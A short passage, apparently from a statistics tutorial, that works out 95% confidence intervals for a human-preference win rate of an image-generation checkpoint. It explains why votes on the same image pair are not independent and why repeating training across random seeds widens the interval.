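The standard error is $\sqrt{0.219/400}=0.023$, and 1.96 times that is 0.046, so the 95% interval runs from 53.4% to 62.6%. It excludes 50%, so people probably prefer this checkpoint, though the preference could be slight.

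Treating the 1,200 individual votes as independent would have given a margin of less than 3 points instead of 4.6. That margin would be too small, because three votes on the same pair of images give little information about how the generators would do on other prompts.

If the team wants to recommend its training method and not just this checkpoint, it has to repeat the training with different random seeds. Suppose two more runs produce win rates of 51% and 60%. The average of the three runs is 56.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points and a standard error of 2.7. With only three runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about 45% to 68%. Because this interval includes 50%, the team doesn't yet have good evidence that the method would produce another checkpoint people prefer, although it does have good evidence that they prefer the first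 one.
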